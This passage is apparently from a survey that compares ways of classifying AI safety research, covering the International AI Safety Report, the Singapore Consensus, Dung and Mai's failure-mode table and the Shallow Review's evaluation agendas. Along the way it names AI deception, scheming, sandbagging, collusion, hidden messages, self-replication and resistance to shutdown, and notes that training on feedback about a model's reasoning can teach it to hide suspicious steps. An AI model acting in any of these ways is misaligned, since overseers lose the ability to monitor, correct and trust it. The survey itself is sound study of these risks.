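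### After the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early October 2026. On the same schedule, the next edition would cover work up to the end of November. The team has told a commenter that it is considering making the review continuous instead of annual. It estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year and expects it will eventually be too large to list by hand at this level of detail, even with help from language models.

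*More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, a 2026 post, also proposes a regularly updated database of research, along with a second one that tracks how many people work on each proposed intervention and for how much of their time. The writer thought software could do most of the updating. The Shallow Review's website and staff estimates meet part of this request, but the estimates are wide ranges that the team revises once a year. Continuous updating would also make the headings harder to manage. The team calls its tree specific to 2025 and expects to adapt it. Each time it did so in a live database, readers would need to know which agendas had only moved to a different heading and which had changed in substance.

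## By threat model: the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* starts from the harms AI could cause. This is more useful than headings such as "black-box safety" to an official who wants to know how researchers are trying to stop people from making weapons with AI. Governments agreed to support the report at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. Its first chapter describes what this AI can do, the second its risks, and the third ways to reduce them.

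The report's second and third chapters use different classification schemes. The second chapter sorts risks by how the harm comes about. The third, where it covers safeguards, mostly sorts them by the point at which they act. Anyone using the report as a guide to research has to work out how the two schemes correspond.

### How harm comes about

In the 2025 edition, malicious use means using AI to harm individuals, organisations or society. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI and go beyond what any individual model can do. The first two categories depend on whether somebody meant to cause harm, and the third on how widely people use AI.

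A risk can pass more than one of these tests. The report puts privacy under systemic risks, since each risk has only one place in its classification. But one of its privacy examples is a malfunction, in which a model accidentally leaks sensitive information from its training data. Another is a malicious actor using AI to infer sensitive facts about particular people.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the three categories and defined systemic risks more precisely, as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They warned that the European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A European regulator might therefore call AI-assisted bioweapons a systemic risk, while the report puts them under malicious use.

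| Category | Risks in the 2025 edition | Risks in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
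| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The number of risks fell from thirteen to eight because the 2026 team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team wanted to complement assessments of AI's broader effects on society, including one by a United Nations panel. The omitted risks had not necessarily become less serious. In 2025, Bengio had reported growing evidence of bias in AI systems and greater concern about privacy.

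Human autonomy is the only new entry. It covers the possibility that people who rely on AI will think less critically, and that some users of AI companions will become lonelier. It also includes automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. The 2025 edition treated automation bias as a weakness of one safeguard, the rule that a person must approve an AI system's decisions, rather than as part of a risk.

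Both editions list loss of control under malfunctions. It refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2025 edition's glossary defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt its behaviour, which is broader than the term's meaning in current research.

The malfunctions category therefore covers both a chatbot that invents a medical fact and a system that escapes its operators' control. This grouping makes sense for policymakers, since nobody intended either harm, but it is much too coarse for researchers. For example, most of the Shallow Review's 74 research agendas would probably go under loss of control, which is only one of the report's eight entries.

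### Safeguards in a different order

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2025) divides safeguards into three groups. The first, training more trustworthy models, changes the model itself. The second, monitoring and intervention, adds checks around the model without changing it, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers. The third, technical methods for privacy, is the only group named after a risk, so a reader worried about privacy can go straight from the section on that risk to the section on its safeguards.

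Ten months later, in a separate update on safeguards, Bengio and colleagues replaced these groups with three stages: training a model, putting it into a product, and monitoring its use after release. They gave safeguards two goals: preventing misuse, and preventing malfunctions or limiting the damage they do. Neither goal corresponds to systemic risks.

The table follows three subjects that moved as the scheme changed.

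| Subject | January 2025 edition | November 2025 update | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Last section of the chapter on risks | Discussed under training safeguards | A section of the chapter on managing risks |
| Privacy | A risk, with its own section of safeguards | Mainly a possible cost of tracking how people use models | No section |
| Society's ability to absorb harm | No section | Named as the last layer of defence, but not discussed | A section of the chapter on managing risks |

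The most informative change is the move of open-weight models. The 2025 edition discussed how releasing a model freely changes the other risks. The 2026 edition discussed how to manage these models, given that nobody can recall them, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run them without being monitored. Research on making such models hard to modify is much easier to find under the 2026 classification.

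The balance of the report also seems to have shifted, with risk management now getting nearly as much space as the risks themselves. According to the contents pages, the chapter on risks took up about 96 pages in 2025 and the chapter on managing them about 57, compared with 52 and 50 in 2026. The layouts differ, so only the ratio between the chapters is comparable across the two years.

Sorting safeguards by stage instead of by risk avoids most repetition. Interpretability, for example, might help researchers find out why a model is biased, why it states falsehoods, or whether it is deceiving them, so a classification by threat model would have to list it under all three. Even sorted by stage, it appears twice in the 2025 edition, under training and monitoring.

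Sorting safeguards by stage also has a drawback, because it does not show which risks each one works well against. Data filtering, for example, is classed as a training safeguard because developers remove texts about a dangerous subject from the data a model learns from. Bengio and colleagues reported that this seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with making weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive language. It is also poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because the coding skill that makes a model useful to attackers is valuable to everyone else.

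In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues published a first update on new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. A second update covered safeguards a month later, so anyone following a single risk also had to read both updates.

### From a risk to the research, and back

Unlearning is a safeguard that addresses several risks. Researchers first proposed it to protect privacy and copyright by removing the influence of particular training data. They later used it to remove knowledge that could help people make explosives or biological and chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. The risk chapter of the 2025 edition lists these risks under four entries in two categories, malicious use and systemic risks. The safeguards chapter covers unlearning in one place, under training models to resist misuse.

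Bengio warned there that current unlearning methods often suppress knowledge without removing it, so a model can appear harmless until somebody restores the knowledge. The November update discusses unlearning in connection with open-weight models, where this weakness matters most because anyone can train a downloaded model further. Bengio and colleagues cited research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed unlearning. The 2026 edition has no section on privacy or copyright, so its list of risks omits the two problems that unlearning was invented to address.

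Market concentration could leave hospitals, banks and other organisations dependent on a few AI systems, so that one fault causes failures everywhere at once. None of the three groups of safeguards in the 2025 edition is aimed at this risk. The subject comes up again in the section on why managing risks is difficult, where Bengio discussed a further concern, that a company may take more risks if it expects a government to rescue it.

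This gap differs from the empty rows in Delaney and colleagues' mapping of company research, which all represented technical work. Better training would do little about market concentration, because the problem comes from many organisations using the same product. Competition law and backup systems are more likely remedies. An empty category in a scheme sorted by threat model may only mean that the threat needs something other than technical research.

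Most risks fall between these two cases. Fake content is easy to follow, because the monitoring section has a part on detecting AI-generated material that refers back to the risk. That part cites, for example, a study in which warning labels raised people's detection of fake videos and audio from 10.7% to 21.6%. Loss of control is harder to follow, because references to it are spread across at least three passages, on errors in human feedback, on AI that answers questions without acting, and on restricting what autonomous systems can do on a computer. Relevant research on using AI to help people check AI appears in a fourth.

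For most risks, a reader can therefore find the kinds of technique that address them with a keyword search and some patience. It is much harder to find the people doing the work, because the text cites papers by number and rarely names research groups. The closest it comes to labeling references by organization is an asterisk, which in the November update marks a reference that an AI company published, or a preprint with at least half of its authors from such companies. The asterisk helps a reader see where companies are describing their own safeguards, but a donor could not use it to choose whom to fund.

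### Two other ways to divide the dangers

Reviewers of alignment research had tried to use threat models before governments became involved. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists Neel Nanda's 2021 *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* among its predecessors. Nanda, an interpretability researcher, separated threat models, which covered work to prevent a particular kind of catastrophe, from agendas, which were plans for building safe AI. He put interpretability in another category, for work that looks useful whatever goes wrong.

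The "problem focus" column in Larsen and Lifland's survey shows why Nanda needed more than one kind of category. Some entries are threat models, such as deception or failures caused by a lack of coordination among AI developers. Others describe an activity, such as engaging the machine learning community. Four of the 24 rows include the word "many".

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to technical safety sorts risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user sets out to do harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly does something its developers would not want, while in a mistake it does not realise that it is causing harm. Structural risks come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault.

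The main difference from the *International AI Safety Report* is that malfunctions become two areas, as four examples show.

| Example | *International AI Safety Report* | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a voice to steal money | Malicious use | Misuse |
| A chatbot gives false medical advice without any sign that it is false | Malfunction | Mistake |
| A system hides what it is doing from its operators | Malfunction | Misalignment |
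| Several industries depend on one model, and it fails | Systemic risk | Structural risk |

The split is useful because the remedies differ. More thorough testing can catch many mistakes, but a system that conceals its behaviour may pass the tests. The split is harder to apply, though, because someone has to judge whether a model knew that an answer was harmful. The category of malfunctions doesn't require that judgement, which suits a report with advisers from so many countries.

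### Techniques that fail under the same conditions

Developers now commonly rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards so that a harmful event gets through only if all of them fail. Bengio and colleagues illustrated this with slices of Swiss cheese that have holes in different places. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Dung and Mai (2026) asked what happens when the holes line up and the safeguards all fail together.

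A single technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% chance of disaster. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failure and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, ten times the chance with the single technique.

Shared failures also affect which research is worth funding. Suppose a developer has a technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, always together with the first, leaves the chance that both fail at 10%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, lowers it to 3%, so the less reliable technique is the better one to fund.

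Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes. Unlike threat models, failure modes are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. The table below reproduces their judgements for five techniques and five failure modes. "Exposed" means the technique may fail under that condition.

| Technique | Safety costs too much | Deception begins early in training | AI systems collude | Checking work is no easier than doing it | Good behaviour in training does not carry over |
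|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Not exposed | Exposed | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Debate | Unclear | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Representation engineering | Not exposed | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Scientist AI | Exposed | Not exposed | Unclear | Not exposed | Not exposed |

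Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns in a model's internal activity that go with a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. The first column is about what Dung and Mai call the safety tax, the performance or money a developer gives up for safety. Building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be very safe, but developers would have to give up so much that many would refuse.

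The other two conditions are sudden jumps in capability and emergent misalignment. With these included, learning from human feedback and weak-to-strong generalization get the same mark in six of the seven columns. The exception is collusion, which cannot arise when only people give the feedback. Both techniques are easy to adopt because they fit the way companies already train models, and Dung and Mai think this is also why they share so many weaknesses.

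Headings by technique describe how researchers work, but they don't show whether two techniques would fail together, which depends on what both assume. In the 2025 Shallow Review, learning from human feedback belongs to iterative alignment, under black-box safety, while weak-to-strong generalization is under "Make AI solve it". A funder who supported one agenda from each heading could easily believe that either would still work if the other failed. Debate shares a heading with weak-to-strong generalization, yet Dung and Mai thought it was one of the few techniques in the comparison that could expose early deception. The Shallow Review's field for the target case comes closer to showing shared weaknesses, because it records whether an agenda is supposed to work on deceptive models, but it reduces all the assumptions to one scale.

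Dung and Mai suggested combining debate with representation engineering, since each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Neither covers the weakness in the last column, which every technique except Scientist AI is exposed to, and they name that weakness as one of the most pressing subjects for research. They thought publicly funded projects might be better placed than companies to pay for expensive approaches like Scientist AI.

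The table records judgements that Dung and Mai call exploratory, and some of them conflict with the paper's text. The discussion describes early deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, but the table also marks the technique as vulnerable to poor carry-over from training. The table marks iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, although the text says it may be prone to both. The conditions also depend on each other. Debate is supposed to expose a deceptive system because its opponent has a reason to point out the lie, but that reason disappears if the two collude.

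The comparison also leaves out monitoring, testing and governance, so it covers only the first layer of the Swiss cheese model. Later layers could fail under different conditions, in which case overall protection would be better than the table suggests. But Bengio and colleagues cited research in which attackers got through several layers by designing an attack for each one. They also noted that training a model on feedback about its written reasoning can teach it to hide suspicious steps while it continues to misbehave. In that case, a safeguard applied in training weakens one that developers rely on after release.

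### Where threat models stop helping

People disagree sharply about threat models. The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that some experts considered loss of control within several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition, which used evidence from before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Someone who thinks a threat is imaginary will see no purpose in the research classified under it. Economists similarly disagree about whether AI will cause lasting unemployment.

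A heading for a disputed threat can still be useful, because officials need to know about work on dangers that may turn out to be real. But any list of threats reflects someone's decision about what to take seriously. Bias was a main entry one year and absent the next, though researchers kept working on it. This limitation is greater in davidad's list of problems, because one person drew it up.

Methods with many uses cause the opposite problem because they fit under almost every heading. Learning from human feedback makes models more helpful, more truthful and less willing to assist criminals, so a reviewer would have to list it under most of the malicious uses and all of the malfunctions, with the same papers at the top of each list.

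Foundational theory has no clear place in a classification by threat model. Larsen and Lifland described MIRI's research as an attempt to resolve basic confusion about what goals and agency are. If it succeeded, it might help with several dangers, but no single danger motivates it, and their entry for MIRI's problem focus begins with "many". The closest match in the *International AI Safety Report* is a paragraph in the section on training about AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. Neither edition's list of risks has a heading for research on the nature of agency.

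## By stage of development: the Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts most of its safeguards by the stage at which they act, so that a technique that helps against many risks needs few entries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to technical safety research as a whole.

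### How the contributors reached agreement

The first edition resulted from a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, prepared a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and research agendas published by companies and government institutes. All participants received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. Tegmark was also one of the five writing coordinators, so "Song and colleagues" and "Tegmark and colleagues" refer to the same group.

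The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries, and the new edition appeared in July. The contributors included staff from competing companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

Both editions are for governments, companies and others who decide what research to fund. The contributors agreed more on which topics deserve attention than on how to prioritize them. Casper and Mindermann acknowledged that views on priorities differed, and neither edition ranks its sections.

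### Assessment, development and control

Song and colleagues divided the research into three parts. Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. Development covers ways to build trustworthy systems. Control covers monitoring a system after development and intervening when something goes wrong, a broader meaning of "control" than the current one.

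These parts are not in chronological order. Risk assessment is listed first because its results help decide whether a company should develop or release a system, but a model must exist before anyone can test it. The boundaries between the parts are also easy to confuse, and the 2025 edition seems to contain one such mistake. The caption to its diagram of overlapping circles places the bioweapons filter under either development or risk assessment, although by the edition's own definitions the choice is between development and control. The 2026 edition has no such diagram.

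Inside the second part, the writers borrowed a sequence from safety engineering:

1. Specification defines how the system should behave, and validation checks that this is what users, developers or society need.
2. Design and implementation cover the choice of training data, the training itself and the assembly of the finished system.
3. Verification checks whether the finished system meets the specification.

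Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. Suppose a company builds a chatbot for people who want to talk about their worries. It specifies that users should rate the conversations highly, trains the model on ratings, and verifies that ratings are also high in new conversations. The chatbot may still have earned those ratings by agreeing with whatever users believe, including beliefs that endanger them. Further tests against the same specification would never reveal the error, because the specification itself is wrong. Casper and Mindermann list this kind of flattery, called sycophancy, as a specification failure and link it to mental health crises and suicides among users.

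Sorting by stage still leaves some repetition. In one 2025 competition, people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Casper and Mindermann cite the competition under risk assessment as evidence of unexpected behaviour, under design as a reason to train more robust models, and under verification as an example of testing by attack.

Both editions also label some topics "areas of mutual interest", meaning that rival companies or countries would lose little by sharing results, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. Risk thresholds and incident reports carry the label in both. The 2026 edition adds shared filters for removing weapons instructions and child abuse material from training data, since no developer benefits from training on either. The label cuts across the stages, like a field recorded for each topic, but the writers did not apply it to every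 topic that qualifies.

### What changed in a year

The table matches the sections of the two editions, with headings slightly shortened.

| 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | **Risk assessment** | |
| Audit techniques and benchmarks; metrology; dangerous capabilities and propensities | System evaluations | Three sections became one |
| Downstream impact; system safety; loss-of-control risk; secure evaluation infrastructure | The same four | New order |
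| **Development** | **Development** | |
| Specification and validation | The same | No longer has separate subsections for one user and for many |
| Training data | The same | Gained research that traces behaviour to training data |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; safer open-weight models | One section became two |
| Truthfulness; avoiding hazardous capabilities | The same two | |
| Targeted model editing | None | No section |
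| Guaranteed safety by design | Part of quantitative verification | Moved from design to verification |
| None | Safer AI agents; multi-agent interaction | New sections |
| Robustness testing | Red-teaming | New name |
| Quantitative and formal verification | Quantitative verification | Took in safety by design |
| Interpretability | Understanding system behaviour and cognition | Lost several topics, gained the psychology of models |
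| Model organisms | None | No section |
| **Control** | **Control** | |
| Conventional monitoring; conventional intervention | Control, monitoring and intervention | Two sections became one |
| AGI and ASI control problem | Controlling highly capable systems | Lost agent foundations |
| | **Societal resilience** | New part |
| AI ecosystem monitoring; societal resilience research | Ecosystem monitoring; incident response and resilience | Moved out of control |
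| None | Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents | New section, partly from ecosystem monitoring |

Metrology is the science of measurement, and ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The 2025 Consensus already had sections on loss-of-control risk and secure evaluation infrastructure. The latter covers ways to let outside testers examine a model without letting them steal it or letting the developer learn exactly which tests they run.

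The largest change in 2026 is the fourth part, societal resilience, which covers preparing society for AI failures and misuse that nobody prevented. Casper and Mindermann explained that growing numbers of incidents had shown prevention to be insufficient. They said the section on open-weight models was there because these models have removable safeguards and, by common benchmarks, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In 2025 the subject had mostly been a paragraph on tampering. The 2026 Consensus added sections on agents because companies and individuals were using many more of them, and because doubts about their safety were holding back adoption.

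In 2025 Song and colleagues called model organisms an important and underrepresented area, citing the survey of company research by Delaney and colleagues. The 2026 edition dropped the section on model organisms without giving a reason. The writers may have thought the gap had closed, or they may have had less room for the subject.

The topic under a heading can also change without any change in the table of contents. In both years, the section on hazardous capabilities covers making a system less dangerous by limiting its autonomy, generality or intelligence. Under autonomy, Song and colleagues proposed training systems that lack agency, while Casper and Mindermann instead discuss sandboxing, which confines an autonomous agent to an environment where it can do little damage.

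The 2026 edition also has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It describes practices already emerging in companies and groups ten principles into three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. Unlike the main report, it puts testing after development, which is closer to the order in which a company would do the work.

### The same priorities for government readers

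A division between design and verification is of little use to an official responsible for child protection, so Casper and Mindermann also listed the priorities under seven policy areas, with section numbers referring to the main text. The next table arranges part of that list by policy area and by the four parts of the main report.

| Policy area | Risk assessment | Development | Control | Societal resilience |
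|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of hacking ability | Retraining open models for harm, as a test | | Faster repair of software flaws |
| Biological and chemical security | Uplift studies | Data filters, lasting unlearning | | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Measuring how often harm occurs | Data filters, removal of the ability to make fake nude images | | Detection tools and watermarks |
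| Mental health and consumer protection | Trials with gradual release | Preventing sycophancy | | Identifying vulnerable users |
| AI agents in the economy | Tests closer to real use | Sandboxing, defences against hidden instructions | Real-time monitoring | Ways to identify agents |
| Open-weight models | | Tests of worst-case misuse, data filters, unlearning | | Tracing where harmful models came from |
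| Loss of control and automated AI development | Tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested | | Readable reasoning, checks on AI overseers | Outside awareness of companies' internal use |

All seven areas draw on societal resilience, but only two draw on control. A short list of priorities shared by all seven also includes one item from the control part, hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments.

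The policy list refers to 16 of the 21 lowest-level numbered sections in the main text. It omits truthfulness, multi-agent interaction, quantitative verification, infrastructure for agents, and the section that contains interpretability. Infrastructure for agents seems to be missing by mistake, because the list refers readers to the section on ecosystem monitoring for ways to identify agents, but that discussion is now in the separate section on agents. Interpretability is a more serious omission because it isn't in the list under any other name. An official who read only the sections listed under loss of control would learn about checking a model's written reasoning but could miss the work on reading its internals.

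The classification by stage puts data filtering under training data, within design and implementation, and the second classification puts it under open-weight models. There Casper and Mindermann cite an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. That model was more than ten times as resistant to later learning the dangerous material as models given safeguards after training.

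The classification by policy area lists data filtering under biological security, child safety and open-weight models. For child safety, the writers say that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards. For open-weight models, they call filtering currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A government might respond to the child safety problem with a rule and to the open-weight problem with a research grant, a difference that is much harder to see when all data filtering is under one heading.

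The main text describes data filtering as an effective way to limit knowledge of how to carry out cyberattacks, so it is puzzling that the policy list does not recommend it for that purpose. The omission is more consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*, which raises doubts about this use of filtering.

### Interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations

The 2025 Singapore Consensus placed interpretability under verification and divided it into five topics. By 2026, research that traces a model's behaviour to examples in its training data had moved to design, and work on whether written reasoning is honest had moved to control. The section on truthfulness also relies on interpretability, since one way to tell a lie from an honest mistake is to find out what the model represents internally as true. The 2025 Shallow Review puts most work on model internals under a single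 heading, white-box safety. That is more convenient for a student learning the methods, but the stage scheme would suit an engineer better because it shows when in the process each method is useful.

Both editions place scalable oversight mainly under control. This is odd because debate and similar methods are often proposals for training a model, which happens before anyone needs to control it. The Singapore Consensus notes the connection in its section on specification, which points ahead to scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. The 2026 edition adds a warning that methods for overseeing very capable AI could also help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. This objection applies to the whole line of work, regardless of the stage at which someone uses it.

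Agent foundations, the theory of how an idealised agent would reason and act, fits this classification least well. Song and colleagues discussed it in a paragraph with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, as part of controlling very powerful systems. The theory concerns what kind of agent to build, so it could equally have gone under design. Casper and Mindermann have no paragraph on either subject. The nearest remaining topic is under risk assessment, where they cite experiments on whether current models resist being switched off. Theoretical work that does not yet apply to any actual system has no stage of development, so it is easy to leave out of a classification by stage.

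Yet the research had not disappeared, and the 2025 Shallow Review has a main heading for theory. The two reviews are compatible because the Shallow Review classifies the work people are doing, while the Consensus classifies the work its contributors think people should do. If a subject has no heading in the Consensus, the contributors did not single it out, but many people may still work on it. A subject listed as a priority may have hundreds of researchers or none, and the Consensus gives no staff estimates.

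The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes the current state of each area more fully than the 2025 version did. Most sections now open with a short note on recent developments, advantages and challenges. According to the note on interpretability, for example, some developers now use it to supplement their alignment tests, but its practical advantage over simpler methods is unclear. That uncertainty gives funders a reason to hesitate that they would not get from the heading alone.

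### Why a problem is still open

Casper and Mindermann wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A list of research priorities is a poor place to show that some problems do not need more research, because every heading implies a need for further study.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, dealt with this by sorting problems in two ways. Their report, led from Oxford, appeared in February, and Casper was one of the contributors. Its main headings are five stages taken from international standards for managing risk:

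| Stage | What an organization does |
|---|---|
| Risk planning | Sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk |
| Risk identification | Looks for sources of risk and the events they could lead to |
| Risk analysis | Gathers information on how likely and how severe the harm would be |
| Risk evaluation | Compares the result with the criteria and decides whether to accept the risk |
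| Risk mitigation | Reduces the risk until it is acceptable |

These are stages in an organization's decisions, whereas the Consensus follows the building and use of an AI system. The word "evaluation" can mislead a reader who moves between the two, because testing a model would come under analysis in Ziosi and colleagues' scheme, where risk evaluation is the judgement that follows. To keep their report manageable, they left out monitoring and review, which risk standards treat as running through every stage, but monitoring takes up much of two parts of the Consensus.

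The second sorting is by why a problem remains open: researchers disagree on the science, emerging AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but do not do it. Ziosi and colleagues also name who is best placed to act on each problem, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or researchers. They propose no solutions, and they warn that a section with few open problems may cover a subject that people understand too poorly to describe its difficulties.

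Two priorities from the Consensus show why the second sorting could be useful. Filters for child abuse material and unlearning that survives retraining are both development work listed under child safety, so neither of the Consensus's own schemes separates them. In the scheme of Ziosi and colleagues, the filters would probably count as a failure of implementation and the unlearning as an unsolved scientific problem. The filters would then be mainly a job for developers and regulators, and the unlearning mainly a job for researchers.

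## How evaluations and control became headings

The Singapore Consensus devotes one of its main parts to control and makes testing the core of another. In the 2023 Shallow Review, published less than two years before the Consensus's first edition, evaluations were one group under a heading about understanding models, and control in its current sense was a single entry named after the non-profit Redwood Research. By 2025 the Shallow Review had made evaluations a main heading with twelve agendas and removed Redwood's name from the control entry.

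A new heading may mean that people have started a new kind of research, or only that reviewers have renamed an old kind or noticed it late. The three editions of the Shallow Review and the earlier reviews by organization are detailed enough to show which happened, and the answer differs between evaluations and control.

### Testing before it had a heading

Reviews sorted by organization list research that tests models under the group that did it. In 2021 Larks put Ought's test of language models in Ought's entry and tagged it "Capabilities". A year later Larsen and Lifland listed Truthful AI's tests of truthfulness under that group's name, with deception as the problem. Both projects tested language models, but a reader would not have thought of them as the same kind of work, because the first label described what the model could do and the second described a failure that the researchers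 feared.

In 2023 the Shallow Review team brought such work together as "Evals", defined as figuring out how a trained model behaves. The main entry covered tests of capabilities. The team estimated that 13 people worked on these at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and about 50 elsewhere, with roughly $20 million between them, not counting the new government institutes. ARC's testing team later became the separate non-profit METR. Other entries in the group covered:

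- red-teaming;
- the search for odd behaviour that nobody had predicted, which the team called "not an agenda but a multiplier on others";
- a Prague group's study of how language models interact.

The last entry, "The other evals (groundwork for regulation)", was a note. The lead author wrote that evaluation groups and governance teams spent much of their time on measurements that politicians could understand and case studies that would shock them, in order to support sensible regulation. The author thought this was arguably the most valuable work of all in the very short term, but wanted readers to distinguish it from research into whether models had dangerous abilities. In one version of the note, the author described the political tests as the ones that "seek confirmation".

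The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. When a test shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer can use the result to decide which precautions to take, and legislators have a reason to act.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* dropped the note. In 2023 the theory of change for capability tests was that developers would learn what their models could do, take precautions and "eventually panic". The main entry in 2024 also included the purpose that the lead author had set aside in 2023. The team added regulators to the people who would learn from the tests, and wrote that nobody could regulate without the tests.

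The 2024 estimate was that more than 100 people worked on capability and safety tests, and another 10 to 50 on red-teaming. Part of the apparent growth may come from a loose definition of the category. The team's examples that year included FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, though neither is specifically about safety.

### Twelve agendas in 2025

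The next table gives the evaluation agendas in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, with the team's paper counts and staff estimates.

| Agenda | What researchers test | Papers | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various redteams | What goes wrong when someone attacks a model | 57 | 100+ |
| Capability evals | Whether a model has a given ability or tendency | 34 | 100+ |
| Other evals | Particular properties such as honesty and flattery | 20 | 20–50 |
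| Autonomy evals | How long and complex a task a model can finish alone | 13 | 10–50 |
| AI deception evals | Whether models learn to deceive, and how | 13 | 30–80 |
| Situational awareness evals | Whether a model knows what it is and when it is being tested | 11 | 30–70 |
| Sandbagging evals | Whether a model underperforms on purpose | 9 | 10–50 |
| AI scheming evals | Whether a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another goal | 7 | 30–60 |
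| WMD evals | Knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons | 6 | 10–50 |
| AGI metrics | Progress towards human-level generality | 5 | 10–50 |
| Steganography evals | Whether a model can hide messages in its output | 5 | 1–10 |
| Self-replication evals | Whether a model can copy itself to other computers | 3 | 10–20 |

The papers add up to 183, and red-teaming and capability evals account for half of them. The lowest staff estimates add up to 361, but this counts some people more than once. For example, METR and the Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong are each named under three of the agendas.

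The paper counts are also a little too high. The list under capability evals includes two works twice. Half a dozen others do not look like tests, including a tool for searching very large collections of text, a funder's call for proposals and an argument for automating safety research soon. They may be there because they fitted no other agenda. But removing them would barely change the size of the section.

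### Why evaluations moved up

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* explains that evals need a top-level section because they are "so massive." Growth is certainly part of the reason, since the review listed more work than before even though it excluded general capability tests that year.

But the headings around evaluations had also changed. In 2023 and 2024, evaluations and interpretability shared the heading "Understand existing models". When the team replaced that heading with a split between black-box and white-box work, interpretability went under white-box safety, and the natural place for evaluations was black-box safety. That section already had 222 outputs, and adding evaluations would have brought it to 405, more than half of the research outputs in the review. Giving evaluations their own main heading therefore kept the new top-level split usable. If the team had kept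 the old headings, it might have left evaluations where they were and added entries.

The team also divided the work more finely. The entry that covered all capability and safety tests in 2024 covered only some of them in 2025. Most of the new agendas had already been mentioned in passing.

| 2025 agenda | Earliest mention in the 2023 or 2024 edition | Years before its own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evals, red-teaming | Had their own entries in 2023 | 0 |
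| Autonomy evals | 2023, an output linked under capability tests | 2 |
| Situational awareness evals | 2023, some researchers mentioned under capability tests | 2 |
| Steganography evals | 2023, a cross-reference under red-teaming | 2 |
| AI deception evals | 2023, part of the summary for Apollo Research | 2 |
| AI scheming evals | 2024, a demonstration linked under capability tests | 1 |
| Sandbagging evals | 2024, a paper linked under capability tests | 1 |
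| WMD evals | 2024, a test of dangerous knowledge called WMDP | 1 |
| Self-replication evals, AGI metrics | No entry or link by that name | None |

Researchers were working on seven of the twelve agendas a year or two before the team gave them entries. This delay is normal for an annual review and wasn't an oversight, since the team had already linked to the work. But a reader who compared only the lists of entries would wrongly conclude that people began studying deception, sandbagging and hidden messages in 2025.

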